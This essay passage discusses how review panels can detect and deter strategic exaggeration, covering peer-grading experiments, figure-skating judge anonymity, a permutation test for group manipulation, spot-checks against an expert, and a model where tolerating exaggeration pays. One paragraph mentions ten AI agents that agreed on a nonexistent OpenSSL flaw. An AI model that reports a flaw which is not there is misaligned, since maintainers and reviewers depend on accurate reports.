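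Hiding a cut-off can make exaggeration worse. A reviewer who wants to block a release and knows the cut-off is 8 will report 8. If the cut-off could be anywhere from 7 to 10, only a 10 is sure to work. Uncertainty discourages exaggeration only when overshooting has a downside for the reviewer, such as embarrassment or a lower accuracy payment.

Secrecy also wastes the main advantage of a strategy-proof rule. If a panel uses the median but its members assume it uses the mean, they will exaggerate anyway. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about a procedure that asks authors to rank their own papers. If authors don't understand why honesty is in their interest, the procedure may fail even though the proof behind it is correct.

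Their reply also addresses a warning from the commentators Wang and Shi that, because conferences recur every year, participants can learn how a procedure responds by experimenting and copying what worked for others. The procedure's first trial, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, had no effect on decisions, so it couldn't show whether authors would learn to manipulate the procedure. ICML 2026 used the resulting scores in its decisions, so it is a more realistic test.

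An experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues shows how quickly people can learn. They recruited 55 students from a graduate course on artificial intelligence for a game that imitates peer grading. Each student played as one of 20 competitors, whose work had values from 1 to 20. Students knew the value of their own work and ranked four others. The game combined the rankings by adding up positions, and the researchers told students to manipulate their rankings to finish as high as possible. In the first four rounds, they played against computer opponents that always ranked honestly.

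The most successful strategy was to rank the work closest in value to the student's own last and the most distant one first. A student with a value of 10 who had to rank works worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would submit the order 2, 16, 7, 12. In the first round, 37% of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify did this, while half reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% used the successful strategy.

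Olckers and Walsh suggest that complexity may discourage manipulation. The first round supports this, but the later rounds suggest that the protection may not last. However, the students knew the rule, received feedback after each round and got a hint after the second, all advantages that real reviewers lack. Reviewers would take longer to learn a secret rule, especially if they served only once.

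### Hiding the reviewers' names

Figure skating has tried both anonymous and public judging. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. A judge who had agreed to trade votes could then no longer prove that they had kept the bargain, and a national federation couldn't check whether its judge had supported its skaters. But the secrecy also prevented journalists and researchers from identifying biased judges.

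In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared results before and after the reform. Skaters had an advantage when a judge from their own country was on the panel, and this advantage grew slightly after the reform. The ISU also replaced the scoring system, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity, but it gives no sign that anonymity reduced favouritism.

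The International Skating Union voted to end anonymous judging before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018). Publishing judges' names didn't stop them from favouring skaters from their own countries. BuzzFeed News found a home-country bump of 3.4 points across 17 major competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, and one of 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics. There are no equivalent figures for individual judges in the anonymous years, because outsiders couldn't match marks to judges. The bump also doesn't prove that judges inflate marks strategically, since they may favour their compatriots without realising it.

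Favouritism did fall later. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) estimates how much more generously judges scored their compatriots in each season and finds two drops. The first came in 2018/19, after the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics and required the commission that reviews judges' marks to report suspected bias at every competition. The second came in 2021/22, when the ISU made those reviews more detailed and, around the same time, suspended another judge for a year.

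These drops may have had other causes. In 2018, for example, the ISU also changed the scale on which judges grade each element of a performance. But the timing suggests that public marks reduce favouritism mainly when somebody checks them and can punish the judge. Being watched may also reduce favouritism by itself. Lechner (2022) argues in *Transparency and Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluation* that a live audience reduces ski jumping judges' bias towards their compatriots.

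A review panel can hide reviewers' names from the people who might reward or punish them and still keep a record of who gave each rating for an auditor to examine.

### Testing a group for manipulation

The ISU's more detailed reviews look for bias in individual judges. The reviewing commission compares a judge's total for a skater with the same judge's totals for the two skaters who placed just above and the two just below. A judge who greatly overrates a compatriot will stand out, but one who adds a point or two may not.

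Stelmakh and colleagues designed a test for groups of reviewers who rank one another's work. It works as follows:

1. For each reviewer, compare the position that their own work reached with its average position if they had ranked the others' work at random. The difference shows how much the reviewer's ranking helped them.
2. Add up these differences for the whole group.
3. Shuffle the authorship records, so that each reviewer counts as the author of somebody else's work, though never of work they reviewed. Calculate the total again, and repeat this many times.
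4. Conclude that there was manipulation if the real total is more favourable to the reviewers than about 95% of the shuffled totals.

An honest reviewer would have submitted the same ranking whoever had written the work, so for an honest group the real total should look like the shuffled ones. The test therefore raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the organiser assigned the work at random and that reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to their own submissions. Stronger students may grade more accurately, which would break the second assumption, but the false alarm rate stayed within 5% when the researchers simulated this.

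The test is more powerful if the organiser has impartial rankings, for example from an instructor. The organiser can then measure how much each reviewer's ranking would have helped that reviewer if everyone else had been honest. Stelmakh and colleagues tried the test with and without impartial rankings on 1,000 random groups of 20 students from their game. Nearly every student tried to manipulate in every round, so a perfect test would have detected manipulation every time.

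| Round | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 (students played each other) | 9% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, detection improved as the students learned, because the test detects only manipulation that works. Reversing the true order brought no advantage, so the test did not detect it. The low figure for the fifth round seems to be bad luck. The assignment of work in that round made manipulation hard to detect, and the test did much better in simulations with other assignments.

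Without impartial rankings, the test can miss manipulation by an entire group. In the fourth round, almost everybody used a strategy that works against honest opponents. The test evaluated each ranking against the other students' dishonest ones, where the strategy didn't necessarily help, and it reported manipulation only 1% of the time. Reporting manipulation at random 5% of the time would have detected it more often. A negative result from this version is therefore not proof of honesty. However, this version needs no extra reviews, and an organiser can combine the evidence from several years of a course.

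The test can show that a conference needs an impartial procedure, such as the partitioning described earlier, but it can't justify punishing anybody because it doesn't identify individuals. It may also do little to deter a reviewer who cares only about their own result.

### Checking reviewers against an expert

To deter individuals from exaggerating, an organiser has to check their reports against something more reliable. Olckers and Walsh describe a peer-grading scheme by Chakraborty and others (2024) that does this. The instructor grades only a few assignments and mixes them into the work that students grade. Students don't know which ones these are, so they have a reason to grade every assignment carefully.

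Suppose 200 students grade five assignments each. If the instructor checks ten assignments at random afterwards, at most 50 students will have graded any of them. If the instructor grades the ten first and gives each student one of them to grade, the instructor can check all 200 students with the same amount of work.

Any unfair grade then has a one-in-five chance of landing on a checked assignment. If the instructor's grade replaces the student's in that case, the student gains nothing from the lie and receives the penalty. The other four times in five, the lie succeeds. The penalty must therefore be more than four times the gain to deter a student who cares only about their average result.

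Students could defeat the scheme if they found out which assignments the instructor had graded. In this example, 20 students would grade each of those assignments and only about four would grade each of the others, so a few friends might identify them by comparing the assignments they were given. The instructor must also allow for honest error, and if the scheme allows differences of up to ten marks, a student can safely take nine marks off every rival's grade.

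Another approach is to audit only when reports disagree. Olckers and Walsh cite a model by Rai (2002) in which people report whether they and their neighbours are poor enough to need aid. If I say I am poor and my neighbour says I am rich, the agency investigates and punishes whoever lied. When neighbours know each other's circumstances perfectly, the threat of punishment can keep everybody honest, so the agency never has to investigate.

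Reviewers seldom have such perfect knowledge, so honest ones often disagree. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as the ten AI agents did when they confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL. Their agreement would never have triggered this kind of audit.

An organiser can also limit exaggeration by asking for evidence with each report. Olckers and Walsh describe a model by Baumann (2023) in which employees competing for a promotion have to support their claims about themselves and one another, which limits how far they can distort the truth. Software teams can ask reviewers for a program that demonstrates each flaw they report. This makes it harder to call a harmless bug critical, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from understating a real one, since a missing demonstration may only mean the reviewer didn't try.

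### When tolerating exaggeration might pay

Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2017), in *Competing for Capital*, argue that a decision-maker can sometimes do better by allowing exaggeration, even if preventing it would take no money or effort. In their simplest example, two entrepreneurs compete for one investment. Each chooses an effort level q between 0 and 1, which the investor can see. This effort is also the probability that the entrepreneur's project is good, and it reduces the entrepreneur's payoff by q²/2. Winning the investment is worth 1 to an entrepreneur, and choosing a good project is worth 1 to the investor.

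If the entrepreneurs must report truthfully whether their projects are good, each chooses an effort of one half. The investor gets a good project unless both are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.75.

If the entrepreneurs can exaggerate, both always claim to have a good project. The investor learns nothing from their claims, so the investor chooses whoever made more effort. Each entrepreneur then tries to outdo the other until both make the maximum effort, so both projects are certain to be good and the investor's payoff rises to 1.

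The entrepreneurs lose from this improvement. Each expects to earn 0.375 when reports are truthful and nothing when both exaggerate, so the three parties together are worse off. An organisation that employs both the reviewers and the decision-maker would bear that loss itself.

The closest parallel among reviewers is outside researchers competing for a software maintainer's attention. If they all call their findings critical, the maintainer can ignore the labels and open the reports that show the most work, such as a tested demonstration of the flaw. Researchers then have a reason to investigate more thoroughly. This works only if the effort is visible and hard to fake. An AI tool can write a long, careful-looking report in minutes, so length is no longer a sign of effort.

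Effort must also be very likely to produce something valuable. Suppose even the greatest effort gives only a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. If both researchers exaggerate, both make that effort, and the maintainer gets a serious flaw 60% of the time. If both report truthfully, each makes an effort of one half, but the maintainer gets a serious flaw 75% of the time because an honest report shows which researcher succeeded.

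The argument doesn't carry over to a panel whose members all rate the same problem. An entrepreneur's effort improves the project, but a reviewer's effort can only make the severity rating more accurate, and exaggeration destroys that accuracy.

Olckers and Walsh make a more modest case for tolerance, arguing that a procedure may still produce good outcomes despite a little manipulation. That can be true when a panel needs only a final score, but it is less likely when an engineer must use the individual ratings to decide which reviewer's concern to investigate first.
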